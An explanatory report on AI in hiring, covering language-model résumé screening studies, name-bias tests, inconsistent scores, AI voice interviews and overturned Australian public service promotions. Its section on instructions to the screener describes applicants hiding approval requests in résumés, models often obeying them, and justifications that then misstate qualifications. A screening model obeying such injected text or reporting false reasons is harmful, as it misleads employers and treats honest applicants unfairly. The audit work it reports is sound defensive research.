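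In a newer account, Amazon describes software that evaluates candidates' fit during initial screening. It says candidates who reach an interview through this software are 24% more likely to get a positive result in the first round. If 25% of interviewees normally succeeded, 31% of these candidates would. The figure is encouraging, but Amazon doesn't say whether these candidates applied for similar jobs to the others, or whether the interviewers knew who had scored well. Like MultiCo's comparison, the figure also measures agreement with interviewers rather than performance at work.

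Amazon now also sells hiring automation to other employers. CGTN (2026) reported that Amazon launched Connect Talent in April, a product for large-scale hiring that interviews candidates and writes notes for recruiters without human intervention. Amazon has automated more of its own hiring since it abandoned its hiring algorithm, but recruiters read the applications that its software does not advance.

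### Telling a better résumé from a worse one

Amazon's first models had to learn from old résumés what a good candidate looked like. A general-purpose language model already contains a great deal of information about jobs and qualifications. This should make its results less random than those of Amazon's tool, and tests suggest that it does.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, made pairs of résumés in which one candidate had every relevant qualification the other had, and more. They had language models write a résumé to meet the requirements of each of 186 real job advertisements, then removed some required qualifications to make a weaker version or added preferred ones to make a stronger one. Nine models compared the pairs: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, Gemma 3 12B, and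 two versions of Llama 3.

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Larger and newer models generally did better, but many did not reach 95%. Castleman and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons were easy, calling a high score necessary but not sufficient. Employers more often have to choose between applicants with different strengths, such as one who knows the right database and another who has managed a team.

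Older and cheaper models can fail at much easier comparisons. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested 13 variants of the free versions of eight AI platforms. Webster wrote three fictitious résumés, for a finance director, an HR manager and a head of fraud prevention, and submitted each one for all three jobs. For the HR job, GPT-4o gave the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. An employer using Grok 3 with a threshold of 65 would have passed all three.

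The form of the question also matters. In a November 2026 audit, Roy and colleagues used a method similar to Castleman's to produce 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. They gave the résumés to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and asked each model 20 times for its verdict on each résumé. The table shows what happened when they removed three required qualifications from a résumé that had met all the requirements.

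| Model | Jobs (of 14) where the average score fell | Jobs (of 14) where it shortlisted the résumé less often | Cut-off that best matched its own shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 | 5 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 12 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 | 2 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 11 | 73 |

The scores out of 100 nearly always fell, but the yes-or-no answers often did not change. For a software engineering job, the average score MiniMax gave dropped from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. An employer who asks only for a yes or no may therefore miss most of what the model can detect.

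Fifteen human experts reviewed some of the same edits, and about 80% of their judgements agreed with the intended order, even though the changes were highlighted for them. When one qualification was removed, the models' average scores fell in 11 to 14 of the 14 jobs (79% to 100%). The comparison is rough, because even a tiny drop in a model's score counted, while an expert could call two résumés equal. But it is no evidence that people are better at this narrow task. Stronger models than those tested are now on sale, so the remaining errors have probably become rarer.

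### Bias without the employer's own data

A language model can't copy an employer's prejudices if it wasn't trained on that employer's past hires. It may have other prejudices from its training text, or from its developer's attempts to remove bias. Researchers test for bias by changing only the name on a résumé.

Webster put 18 names suggesting Black, Hispanic or White men and women on résumés, and compared the scores with those of the same résumés without a name. The results differed in direction and size. For the HR job, Le Chat's faster model scored résumés with White men's names about 6 points lower than the nameless version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored those with Black men's names about 6 points lower for the same job, though the evidence for this was weaker. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked down all six groups on the underqualified fraud résumé, by between 8 and 24 points, so it seems to have reacted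 to the presence of any name. Castleman and colleagues also found models that favoured Black and women candidates for some jobs, including software engineering, the reverse of the bias in Amazon's tool.

Grok 3, the model that could not tell the finance and HR résumés apart by job, showed no differences between names on them. Webster calls this an "illusion of neutrality", because a screener that gives everybody about the same score will pass a bias test while being useless. An employer who relies on a bias audit when buying software should therefore also ask for a test of competence.

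Roy and colleagues reported little or no bias from names in any of their four models, but their detailed results show 29 significant differences between ethnic groups for Nemotron and none for the other three. That test used 400 names common among five ethnic groups in the United States. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. A test of Indian surnames found no overall difference by caste, but GPT-OSS scored two otherwise identical engineers 55 and 78.

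Three of the four showed no significant group differences, which is a better result than Webster's, but the tests used different résumés and models, so they do not establish a trend. Bias now depends on the model and the job, so an employer has to test the combination it uses. Removing names is easy and would prevent the effects measured here, but not any bias based on other details, such as attendance at a women's college.

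### One résumé, several scores

For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Staff created ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and sent the same CV to each. Talenteria's scores for the legal officer applications ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and a threshold of 6 would have rejected two of the ten. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications 28%, but it scored another CV, written by ChatGPT, at both 55% and 78%.

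Talenteria was using a GPT-4-generation OpenAI model. It told Privacy International that it has since moved to GPT-5 and that recruiters can now replace the software's score with their own. Manatal did not reply, and the test does not identify Manatal's model. Ten applications per job are enough to show that scores vary but too few to measure precisely how much.

An employer can reduce random variation without a better model, by scoring each résumé several times and taking the average. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average of nine independent scores varies by

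0.6 ÷ √9 = 0.2

points. Many models also need little help. Ten of Webster's 13 variants had good or excellent reliability over three runs. Grok 3 had the worst, although its scores hardly moved, because it drew so few distinctions between résumés that there was almost nothing to reproduce.

Averaging does not help when the variation has a pattern. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek and Nemotron chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer can run each comparison in both orders and treat a split result as a tie, but this doubles the number of queries.

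A change of model is harder to handle. As the table shows, the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlist was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek, so a score of 65 would pass with MiniMax and fail with DeepSeek. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, which may include a new model or new scoring rules. Applicants on either side of an update may therefore face different standards even if the employer keeps the same threshold. Better models will not remove this problem, because adopting one is also a change of model. To avoid it, the employer would have to score everyone again or keep one version for the whole recruitment round.

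Inconsistent search results also lead some recruiters to do the work themselves. *Boolean Clashes*, an opinion article about AI-driven candidate searches, describes how the same query can return different people a few hours later. To regain control, these recruiters run many searches, save all the results in a spreadsheet and review them by hand, which uses up the time the software was supposed to save.

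### Applications written by AI

Privacy International also had ChatGPT write CVs from the job advertisements and submitted them without corrections. The education section of the technologist CV still contained a placeholder for the degree, subject and institution. The ChatGPT CVs nevertheless scored higher than the human-written ones on both platforms.

Privacy International calls this "AI favouritism", but its comparison doesn't separate a CV's style from its claims. The human-written technologist CV was a poor match for the job, scoring between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10 on Talenteria. ChatGPT had the job advertisement and could claim whatever the employer wanted, so the software may have rewarded the claims rather than the style. The software still failed, since a recruiter would surely have noticed that ChatGPT's CV had a blank in square brackets where the candidate's degree should have been.

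*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) provides better evidence of a preference for style. It compared résumés of equivalent content and found that language models systematically preferred the versions they had written themselves to human-written ones, even after controlling for quality. The preference was stronger in larger models, so this fault may grow as models improve. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) also examines changes to a résumé's presentation that leave the candidate's competence unchanged.

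Keywords can lead a screener to rate a candidate too high or too low. Webster submitted a service worker's résumé that mentioned financial terms in irrelevant contexts, such as overhearing a conversation about working capital. The added terms led some models to rate it much higher for a finance director's job. On Talenteria, a programmer who knew Rust, C++, Python and JavaScript got one star out of four because the expected answer also included Java and C#. Talenteria replied that such questions are for strict requirements, like a licence or a work permit. A stronger model should handle both cases better, because the candidates supplied the information it needs.

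A language model can't tell from a résumé whether a well-written claim is true. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants have a skill the employer needs. In the past, 18 of them mentioned it, and so did 8 of the 80 who lacked it, so 69% of the 26 people who claimed the skill had it. Now suppose everyone uses a chatbot to fit their résumé to the advertisement, and the claim appears on the résumés of all 20 applicants who have the skill and 60 who don't. Only 25% of the people who claim the skill now have it, and even a perfect reader, whether a model or a recruiter, could do no better from the résumés alone. Having people read the same résumés therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the employer needs other evidence, such as a work sample, an interview or a reference.

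### Instructions to the screener

Some applicants go further and hide text in a résumé that tells the software to approve them. Roy and colleagues tested this with several kinds of request, and without protection three of their four models frequently followed the requests. Language models receive both the employer's rules and the applicant's résumé as text, so they may treat a sentence in the résumé as another rule. Amazon's old scorer counted terms, so applicants could have added words to raise their scores, but it could not follow instructions.

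Employers can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a résumé by telling it to treat the résumé only as evidence and by marking the applicant's text to separate it from the rules. In the audit, such measures cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, although one that worked on the other models failed on Nemotron. Employers also have to guard against their own staff. When no rule specified who could change the criteria, the models granted 65% of unauthorised users' requests to waive a requirement and shortlist someone. Clear permissions and marking reduced this to about 1%.

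A recruiter who checks the model's output may not notice when a request from an applicant or user has changed its decision. In all 93 cases where such a request reversed a decision, the model's justification also contained a new error, such as recording a missing qualification as present. This happened in only 8 of the 2,098 attempts that failed to change the decision. To find the error, the recruiter would have to compare the justification with the résumé, which takes much of the time that automation was meant to save. She may also be less critical than the employer hopes, since experiments have found that biased recommendations change reviewers' decisions.

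### The missing evidence on job performance

All these tests measured how models read résumés, and none tracked anyone after they were hired. Roy and colleagues say their experiments do not establish whether the scores predict employment outcomes. Even if a model recognises every qualification listed in an advertisement, those may be the wrong qualifications for the job.

Amazon's later system was an attempt to learn from employees who had done well. A language model given only a résumé and a job advertisement has no information about who succeeded at the employer. Training it on past hires would supply that information, but would again risk copying managers' prejudices.

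## Automated interviews: from scoring faces to AI interviewers with human decisions

An employer that can't trust the skills listed on a résumé can ask the candidate about them, but interviewing takes a recruiter far longer than reading a résumé. Software can save some of that time by scoring a recording of the candidate's answers. It can also conduct the interview, with a recruiter judging the answers afterwards.

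### HireVue's analysis of faces

HireVue built its business on recorded video interviews. Candidates answered set questions, and its software scored the recordings using their words, voices and facial movements. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that the facial analysis assigned traits and qualities to applicants' expressions. By 2021, the platform had hosted more than 19 million video interviews for over 700 customers. MultiCo's vendor offered scores from the same three kinds of data, but the company's HR team thought them too unreliable to use.

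In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. According to EPIC, HireVue claimed to collect "tens of thousands" of biometric data points from candidates' interviews, and used secret algorithms to judge each person's employability from them. Some of the algorithms were secret even to HireVue, presumably because a model learns its weights from data without producing reasons for them. EPIC argued that candidates therefore could not know how the company used their data, or consent to it.

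When HireVue gave up facial analysis, EPIC (2021) recalled that the complaint had also called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias. The complaint accused HireVue of deceiving people by denying that it used facial recognition. HireVue may have been using the term in its narrower sense, identifying people from their faces, but candidates' expressions could still affect their scores.

HireVue announced on 12 January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. According to Maurer, it had stopped using it the previous March. HireVue wrote that it had "proactively" removed the visual component from all its new assessments because software had become much better at analysing language. It said its internal research had found that visual analysis no longer added significantly to the prediction once a model had the candidate's words. This is plausible, because if candidates who smile a lot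 also talk with enthusiasm, the transcript already contains most of the information in the smile.

EPIC noted that HireVue had also acknowledged the public outcry. HireVue dropped the feature within months of the complaint, so outside pressure and the research may both have mattered. They would have reinforced each other, since a vendor has little reason to defend an unpopular feature that adds almost nothing to accuracy. HireVue published the conclusions of an outside audit at the same time. A firm founded by the writer Cathy O'Neil examined one assessment for early-career candidates as a representative case and concluded that it worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

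HireVue stopped analysing candidates' faces, but this did not return any decisions to recruiters. The software continued to score candidates' words, and Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) pointed out that it still used intonation and behaviour.

### Recruiters against a scorer that reads transcripts

Software that scores only a candidate's words can do better than recruiters who watch or listen to the interview, at least by one measure. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three real jobs in the US technology sector in 2024, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator. About 1,000 applicants completed recorded interviews on a commercial platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used. The platform's software transcribed the answers and scored the text from 0 to 5. At least one of four professional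 recruiters also watched or listened to each interview and scored it by the same criteria.

A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found about 80% of them. Among these, a candidate whose AI score was one standard deviation above average was 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role than an average candidate, whose chance was about 44%. The difference for the recruiters' scores was 4 points. When both scores were included in the same model, the AI score kept nearly all its predictive power and the recruiters' score lost most of its, though the gap between the two was significant only at the 10% level.

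The software had learned from people. Its developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so its scores average out the quirks of many raters, while most applicants in the trial presumably had one recruiter on one particular day. A panel of recruiters might therefore seem a fairer opponent. But when all four recruiters rated the same 100 candidates, their scores correlated at 0.66, and from this one can estimate the reliability of a four-person average:

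(4 × 0.66) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.66) ≈ 0.89

Using a panel would raise the recruiters' correlation with later employment by a factor of √(0.89 ÷ 0.66), or about 1.16. That would take it from roughly 0.08 to about 0.09, still below the software's correlation of roughly 0.14.

Avery and colleagues think recruiters formed an impression early and stuck to it. Recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated at more than 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the software. The recruiters' later scores also added almost nothing to the prediction. If the high correlations came from candidates performing consistently, those scores should still have improved the prediction a little.

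Even so, the AI score accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Finding work somewhere within a year is also a loose measure of how well someone would have done in these three jobs. Since many large employers used the platform, some applicants may have got their new jobs partly because the same software scored them well again.

The software and the recruiters also preferred different people. Men were 59% of those who completed the interviews, 62.9% of the recruiters' top group and 48.1% of the software's top quarter. On the software's list, the ratio of men's selection rate to women's was therefore

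(0.481 ÷ 0.59) ÷ (0.519 ÷ 0.41) ≈ 0.64

which falls below the four-fifths rule's 0.80, to the disadvantage of men. On the recruiters' list, women's rate was about 85% of men's, which passes. An employer that switched to the software to help women could thus have acquired an adverse-impact problem it did not have before, and would need evidence of validity to defend the result.

### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

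Language models can now hold spoken conversations, so software can ask the questions while a recruiter judges the answers. The largest test of this arrangement took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the outsourcing company Teleperformance. PSG hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications the firm received between March and June 2025. The firm randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

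The voice agent and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. At the start of each call, the agent said that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the transcript, the recording and the test results, and decided whether to make an offer.

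In a survey of the firm's recruiters, 61% predicted that AI-led interviews would be of lower quality, and 48% predicted that the people hired through them would be less likely to stay. The results for the two groups without a choice were as follows.

| Outcome | Recruiter interviewed (13,557 applications) | AI interviewed (40,103 applications) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.7%) | 3,904 (9.7%) | +12% |
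| Started the job | 763 (5.6%) | 2,653 (6.6%) | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 626 (4.6%) | 2,172 (5.4%) | +17% |

Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review that uses a later version of the paper, puts the increase at 18% for both starts and retention.

The retention figure is easy to misread, because it counts everyone who applied. Among people who started work, the share still there after a month was

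626 ÷ 763 ≈ 82% with a recruiter, and 2,172 ÷ 2,653 ≈ 82% with the AI.

People hired after AI interviews were no more likely to stay once they had started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that they were 6% more likely to stay, but in the paper that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including many who never started. The whole gain came before people started work. Recruiters made more offers after AI interviews, and 68% of those offers led to a start, compared with 65% when a recruiter had done the interview.

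That second difference matters because recruiters might have made the extra offers simply by lowering their standards. If so, more of the new hires would probably have failed the clients' checks or dropped out of training, and a smaller share of offers would have led to a start. But applicants in this market often apply to several firms at once, and a weaker applicant with no other offer may be the most likely to turn up. Employers had dismissed about 41% of those who left in both groups, so the reasons for leaving give no sign of worse hires.

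A revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) added evidence on job performance, reporting "no decline in the productivity of hired workers". This makes the case for AI interviews stronger than it was in 2025, though it doesn't show that the workers hired performed better. Since the study ended, Jabarian has served as the firm's unpaid Chief AI Economist.

### What changed when recruiters stopped interviewing

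Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Recruiters were more likely than the AI to end a call when they discovered a problem, such as an applicant living too far away. This saves time, but it leaves the employer with less information about the applicant if the problem turns out to be smaller than it seemed. In 5% of the AI's interviews the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI, and in 7% the system broke down. The offer rates in the table include these applicants, and the AI group's rate was still higher.

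Recruiters scored the AI-led interviews slightly higher than the ones they had conducted themselves, with averages of 2.01 and 1.90 on a three-point scale. All of the increase came from applicants who got a 2 instead of a 1. Fuller answers may have helped some applicants who would have made a poor impression in a short call.

But in the experiment, recruiters evaluated the interviews they had conducted themselves, while recruiters who had never spoken to the applicants evaluated the AI-led ones. Someone who didn't take part in an awkward conversation may judge it more kindly, or more fairly. To separate this from the effect of the AI, the firm would have needed another group in which one recruiter conducted each interview and a different one evaluated the recording. If applicants in that group had also received more offers, employers could have had part of the benefit without AI.

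Recruiters also relied less on interviews they had not conducted. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when a recruiter had done the interview, and by about 7 points when the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters gave somewhat more weight to the English test. They were presumably unsure how to judge a conversation they had only read or heard, and the test gave them a separate measure.

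This caution may have slowed hiring at PSG. Among successful applicants who applied remotely, those interviewed by the AI reached the interview sooner, but they then waited a median of 6.7 days for recruiters to make an offer, against 2.6 days when a recruiter had done the interview. The median time from first application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it.

Whether the firm saves money depends on the price of the software. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview by a recruiter in a low-wage country costs $2.48, and assume a set-up cost of $10,000 for the AI. If the AI costs $1.30 per interview, it pays for itself after

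10,000 ÷ (2.48 − 1.30) ≈ 8,475

interviews. At their highest price, $3.03, it never does. The calculation has no term for the time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they did not conduct, which could use up much of a saving of $1.18.

The experiment, though large, does not show whether the human decision was worth keeping, because recruiters decided in every group. Avery and colleagues compared how software and recruiters judged interviews, and their results give some reason to think that automating the judgement as well as the interview would not have made the judgement worse. An employer might still want a recruiter involved to catch breakdowns, or because applicants expect one.

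### Checking the skills on a résumé

In jobs that need technical skills, an AI interview can test skills that candidates only claim on a résumé. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform. Its AI interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, sets programmers a short coding task, and rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Two of the paper's authors have positions at micro1.

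The first experiment used four real job openings and the 1,108 applicants who completed the interview. Aka and colleagues randomly divided these applicants between recruiters who saw only the résumé and its automated score, and recruiters who also saw the AI's report on the interview. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the hiring manager's interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

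Few candidates reach a shortlist, so the estimate is imprecise. The difference was 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, which gives a 95% interval of roughly

17.5 ± 1.96 × 8.5, or 1 to 34 points.

The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job. The platform invited one group to an AI interview before any recruiter looked at them, and sent the other group's applications straight to recruiters. The pass rate was again higher in the AI interview group, by a similar 20 percentage points, but the standard error was 11.8, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43. Two results in the same direction are more convincing than either alone, but this estimate is too imprecise for an employer to count on a gain of 20 points.

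The evidence for why the gain occurred is stronger than the evidence for how large it was. In the second experiment, the AI rated about 21% of those who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed on their résumés. An independent expert reviewed 60 recorded interviews and agreed with the AI on 96% of its judgements about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill.

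The report was most useful for junior candidates, who have little work history to judge. On past data from the platform, a model using ordinary information about candidates ranked a successful junior candidate above an unsuccessful one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the AI's report raised this to 79%. For more senior candidates, it raised the figure from 78% to 86%. Aka and colleagues therefore treat their results as the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve. As at MultiCo, they measured success by the hiring manager's opinion, not by how candidates performed at work.

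### Applicants who drop out and applicants who choose

All these comparisons of interview scores depend on applicants agreeing to the interview, and many do not. At micro1, 75% of those invited never completed it. The employer saved its recruiters' time partly by taking up the time of applicants who did. At 35 minutes each, the 1,108 people in the first experiment spent about 650 hours in total interviewing for four advertised positions.

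Avery and colleagues measured the effect of interview format by randomly assigning 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live Zoom interview, 68% attended, and of those asked to record an interview, 40% completed it. Telling applicants that AI rather than people would score the recording made a difference of only about 3 points, which could easily be chance. Completion was only about 6 points lower for video recordings than for audio ones, and both were far below the live interview, so the camera was not the main deterrent.

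The employer lost strong applicants as well as weak ones. Among applicants whose résumés scored in the top quarter, 40% completed the recorded interview, the same share as in the whole group. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. In a separate survey experiment with 606 people, those who imagined being invited to a recorded interview thought the employer had invited more of their rivals, and rated the process as less fair.

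Applicants in the Philippines seemed much more willing. Of those who were given a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI over a recruiter. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the AI could interview them immediately and at any hour. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, because applicants who did not choose in time got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and asked them to decide. Being already on the phone gave them a reason to get the interview over with. In a later survey, which only 14% of those invited completed, respondents rated AI interviews as less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, against 6.0% with a recruiter).

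Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a recruiter. An employer could therefore use the choice itself to help judge applicants. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of this by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on the same experiment. In the model, if the firm ignores the choice, applicants benefit from having it, but the firm hires more people who don't suit the job. If the firm uses the choice, the firm and the ablest applicants gain, while weaker applicants do worse than if the firm assigned interviewers at random. In simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall result, but that depends on the model's assumptions, and no employer has yet tested it on applicants.

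For remote applicants in the Philippines, recruiters could not see who had chosen the AI interviewer and who had been given no choice. An employer offering the option could also hide this information from recruiters to avoid penalising applicants who take it.

### Accents, disabilities and other jobs

An AI interview depends on turning speech into text. If the software transcribes an answer wrongly, it may ask the wrong follow-up question, and the transcript will contain something the applicant never said. Jabarian and Henkel list accents, background noise and differences in speaking speed among the difficulties for such systems. Their applicants were seeking English-speaking telephone work in a country whose accent, they note, is close to a typical American one, so this was a fairly easy test. None of the three trials set out to measure how applicants with strong accents, a stammer or a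 hearing impairment fared.

One result from the American trial suggests the danger. The software gave no score to 25 people who had completed their interviews, because their answers were too short. Some may have had little to say, but people who find speaking difficult also tend to give short answers. Analysing only the words, as HireVue's critics might have wished, protects these people from being judged on their face or tone of voice, but their short answers could still leave them without a score.

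A recruiter can correct the error if she listens to the recording. Recruiters at PSG did this as part of their job. At micro1, recruiters received a link to the video and transcript with each report but typically did not use it. Several recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said they used AI to summarise their own conversations with candidates. They often passed the summaries on to hiring managers, with little sign that they had checked them. The hiring manager then makes the decision from a summary that possibly nobody has compared with what the candidate said.

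The trials also covered only customer service, junior programming and a few other technology jobs. Call centre employees spend most of their time talking clearly to strangers, so a telephone interview closely resembles their work. It resembles the work of a warehouse worker or a nurse much less. Jabarian himself thinks voice AI is currently best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. Before using it more widely, an employer could collect recordings from applicants with different accents and speech impairments, have someone correct the transcripts, and see how many scores change.

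## Promotions overturned in the Australian public service

Australian public servants who apply for a promotion that goes to a colleague can ask the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official, to have a committee compare the two of them. None of the earlier cases involved this kind of outside review of individual decisions. In 2021–22 the committees overturned 12 promotions across the public service, 11 of them from one heavily automated recruitment round at Services Australia, the agency that delivers social security payments and Medicare.

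### A round without a selection panel

Services Australia employs more than 34,000 people and often fills many posts from a single advertisement. In late 2020 it wanted to hire faster and with less work for its staff, according to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022). That December it advertised jobs at two grades, APS 5 and APS 6, using the same selection criteria for both, and received about 18,000 applications. It outsourced the selection to a recruitment firm, which ran the whole process online.

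Candidates took a series of assessments that included psychometric tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers. Each assessment had a threshold, and candidates who missed it were eliminated. The rating on the last assessment determined whether a candidate entered the APS 5 pool, the APS 6 pool, both or neither. From August 2021, Services Australia filled vacancies from these pools and promoted 747 public servants.

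Linda Waugh, the Commissioner at the time, described the techniques as AI-assisted and automated, but did not specify which assessments AI scored. Psychometric tests and questionnaires usually come with a scoring key and don't need AI. AI was most likely used to score the videos, though the contractor's staff may have watched them. Services Australia had no selection panel to sift or interview candidates. An official still had to approve each promotion, but by then the assessments had determined who was in the pool.

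A series of thresholds loses good candidates even if each assessment is fairly accurate. Suppose there are three, each of which passes 90% of the suitable candidates, and their errors are unrelated. The share of suitable candidates who pass all three is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

so more than a quarter of them drop out. Placing people by their last rating also discards information. A candidate who excelled at everything except the final step would rank below one who scraped through the earlier steps and then did well. In her advice to other agencies, Waugh wrote that judging candidates on several different techniques together is likely to be more accurate than relying on one.

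### How a promotion review works

A rejected applicant usually isn't told who won or on what evidence, so she can't show that she was better than the winner. She could in principle claim discrimination, but the law firm Holding Redlich knew of no reported Australian case over biased AI in recruitment when it wrote about the rules that the public service adopted in 2026.

A public servant who is passed over for a promotion has 14 days to apply for a review after the agency publishes the promotion in the official gazette. She and the promoted colleague can each submit a statement, which may include evidence that the original selection didn't consider, and the agency must hand over its selection records. A committee of three independent members then compares the two candidates, and can interview them or contact referees. If the committee finds that she has more merit, it makes a new promotion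 decision, which the agency must accept.

These committees judged the people afresh rather than examining whether the selection process was sound. They could therefore find a wrong result without knowing how the software had scored anyone, and the applicant didn't have to prove a fault in it. Parliament created the right to this review mainly to prevent nepotism. Waugh wrote that her office discovered only that year that it could also detect unintentional faults in new selection methods.

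Only permanent public servants at APS 5 or below can seek a review of a promotion, and only when another permanent public servant wins a permanent job at the same location, at APS 6 or lower. Applicants to Services Australia from outside the public service had no such right. Across the public service in 2021–22, 84% of eligible applications came from people who had won promotions in the same round and challenged colleagues' promotions as a precaution, in case someone challenged theirs. Most of these applications lapse.

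### What the committees found

The Commissioner's office received 279 applications about the Services Australia round and formed 16 committees, which reviewed 115 of the 747 promotions and overturned 11, or 9.6%. Committees reviewed 154 other promotions that year and overturned one, or 0.6%. If the reviewed promotions from the round had been no more likely to be overturned than the others, and the decisions were independent, the chance that at least 11 of the 12 overturned promotions would come from the round is below one in a thousand.

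The size of the round does not explain this. Services Australia had often run bulk rounds before, and in earlier years committees across the public service had overturned only about 1% of the promotions they reviewed.

Waugh concluded that the process "was not always meeting its key objective" of finding the candidates with the most merit. Under the Public Service Act, merit requires a competitive assessment of candidates' relative suitability, based on comparing their work-related qualities with those the job genuinely requires. Her office discussed with Services Australia how well the techniques had made that comparison, how the agency had measured overall suitability, and how the whole process was designed. She did not find that AI had scored anyone wrongly, and she named no single step as the cause. Press coverage was less careful about the cause, as the title of Coade's *Third-party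 AI throws spanner in works for fair APS recruitment process* (2022) suggests.

It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed to the problems, because Services Australia also brought in a contractor, moved everything online, added a series of thresholds and removed the panel at the same time. A round with the same thresholds and no AI might have gone just as badly.

Some of the 11 decisions may not have been errors when the agency made them. A committee judges merit as it stands on the day of the review, so an applicant can cite a course she has taken or time she has spent in a higher job since applying. In this round, at least eight months passed between the advertisement and the first promotions. But the people promoted had the same time to improve, and committees elsewhere followed the same rule and overturned far fewer decisions.

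The lack of a panel may have raised the overturn rate in another way. After an ordinary selection, the committee reads the panel's interview notes and its reasons for preferring the winner, and may be inclined to agree. Without a panel, the committees had no such reasons to read, so they might have overturned more decisions even if the assessments had been as accurate as a panel.

Waugh also did not report how far the 11 successful applicants had got in the selection process. If they had failed an assessment, the tests or the thresholds were at fault, but if they were already in the pool and the agency had promoted someone else from it, the problem may have been how its managers chose.

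The rate also can't be applied to the other 632 promotions. Staff who felt sure they were better than the winner were presumably more likely to ask for a review, which would make errors rarer among the promotions nobody challenged. But a committee compares the winner only with the people who asked for a review, so even when it upheld a promotion, a better candidate might have been among the thousands who didn't ask or had no right to.

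Waugh reported that Services Australia reviewed its recruitment thoroughly and identified changes for future bulk rounds, without listing them. To help with the extra work the round had created, Services Australia also paid for two more positions in the Commissioner's small office for six months, more hours for committee chairs, and a consultant to start automating the handling of applications.

### The union's account

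Rebekah Fawcett, deputy secretary of the Community and Public Sector Union, gave a more specific explanation to a parliamentary committee in 2024. She said Services Australia had ruled out workers with a proven record because their videos or written applications "failed to use language that the algorithm was searching for". The Canberra Times' *Public Sector AI Hiring Practices Under Scrutiny in the Australian Public Service* (2024) linked her remark to the 11 overturned promotions, but Waugh had reported nothing about missing words. The explanation is plausible, given how résumé scorers have behaved elsewhere, but it is still only the union's claim.

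A Services Australia spokesperson told the newspaper that staff made all recruitment decisions and that the agency did not use AI to screen résumés or assess video interviews. Its contractors did use AI-assisted tools to help assess applications. The spokesperson used the present tense, so the denial does not establish who or what scored the videos in the earlier round.

The union had also surveyed 1,800 public servants, 640 of them at Services Australia. About a third of those 640 had been through a recruitment process that used AI, and two-thirds of that group, roughly 137 people, reported problems with it. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey. A "problem" could also be anything from a poor question to a wrongful rejection, so the figures show discontent but don't measure how often the software was wrong.

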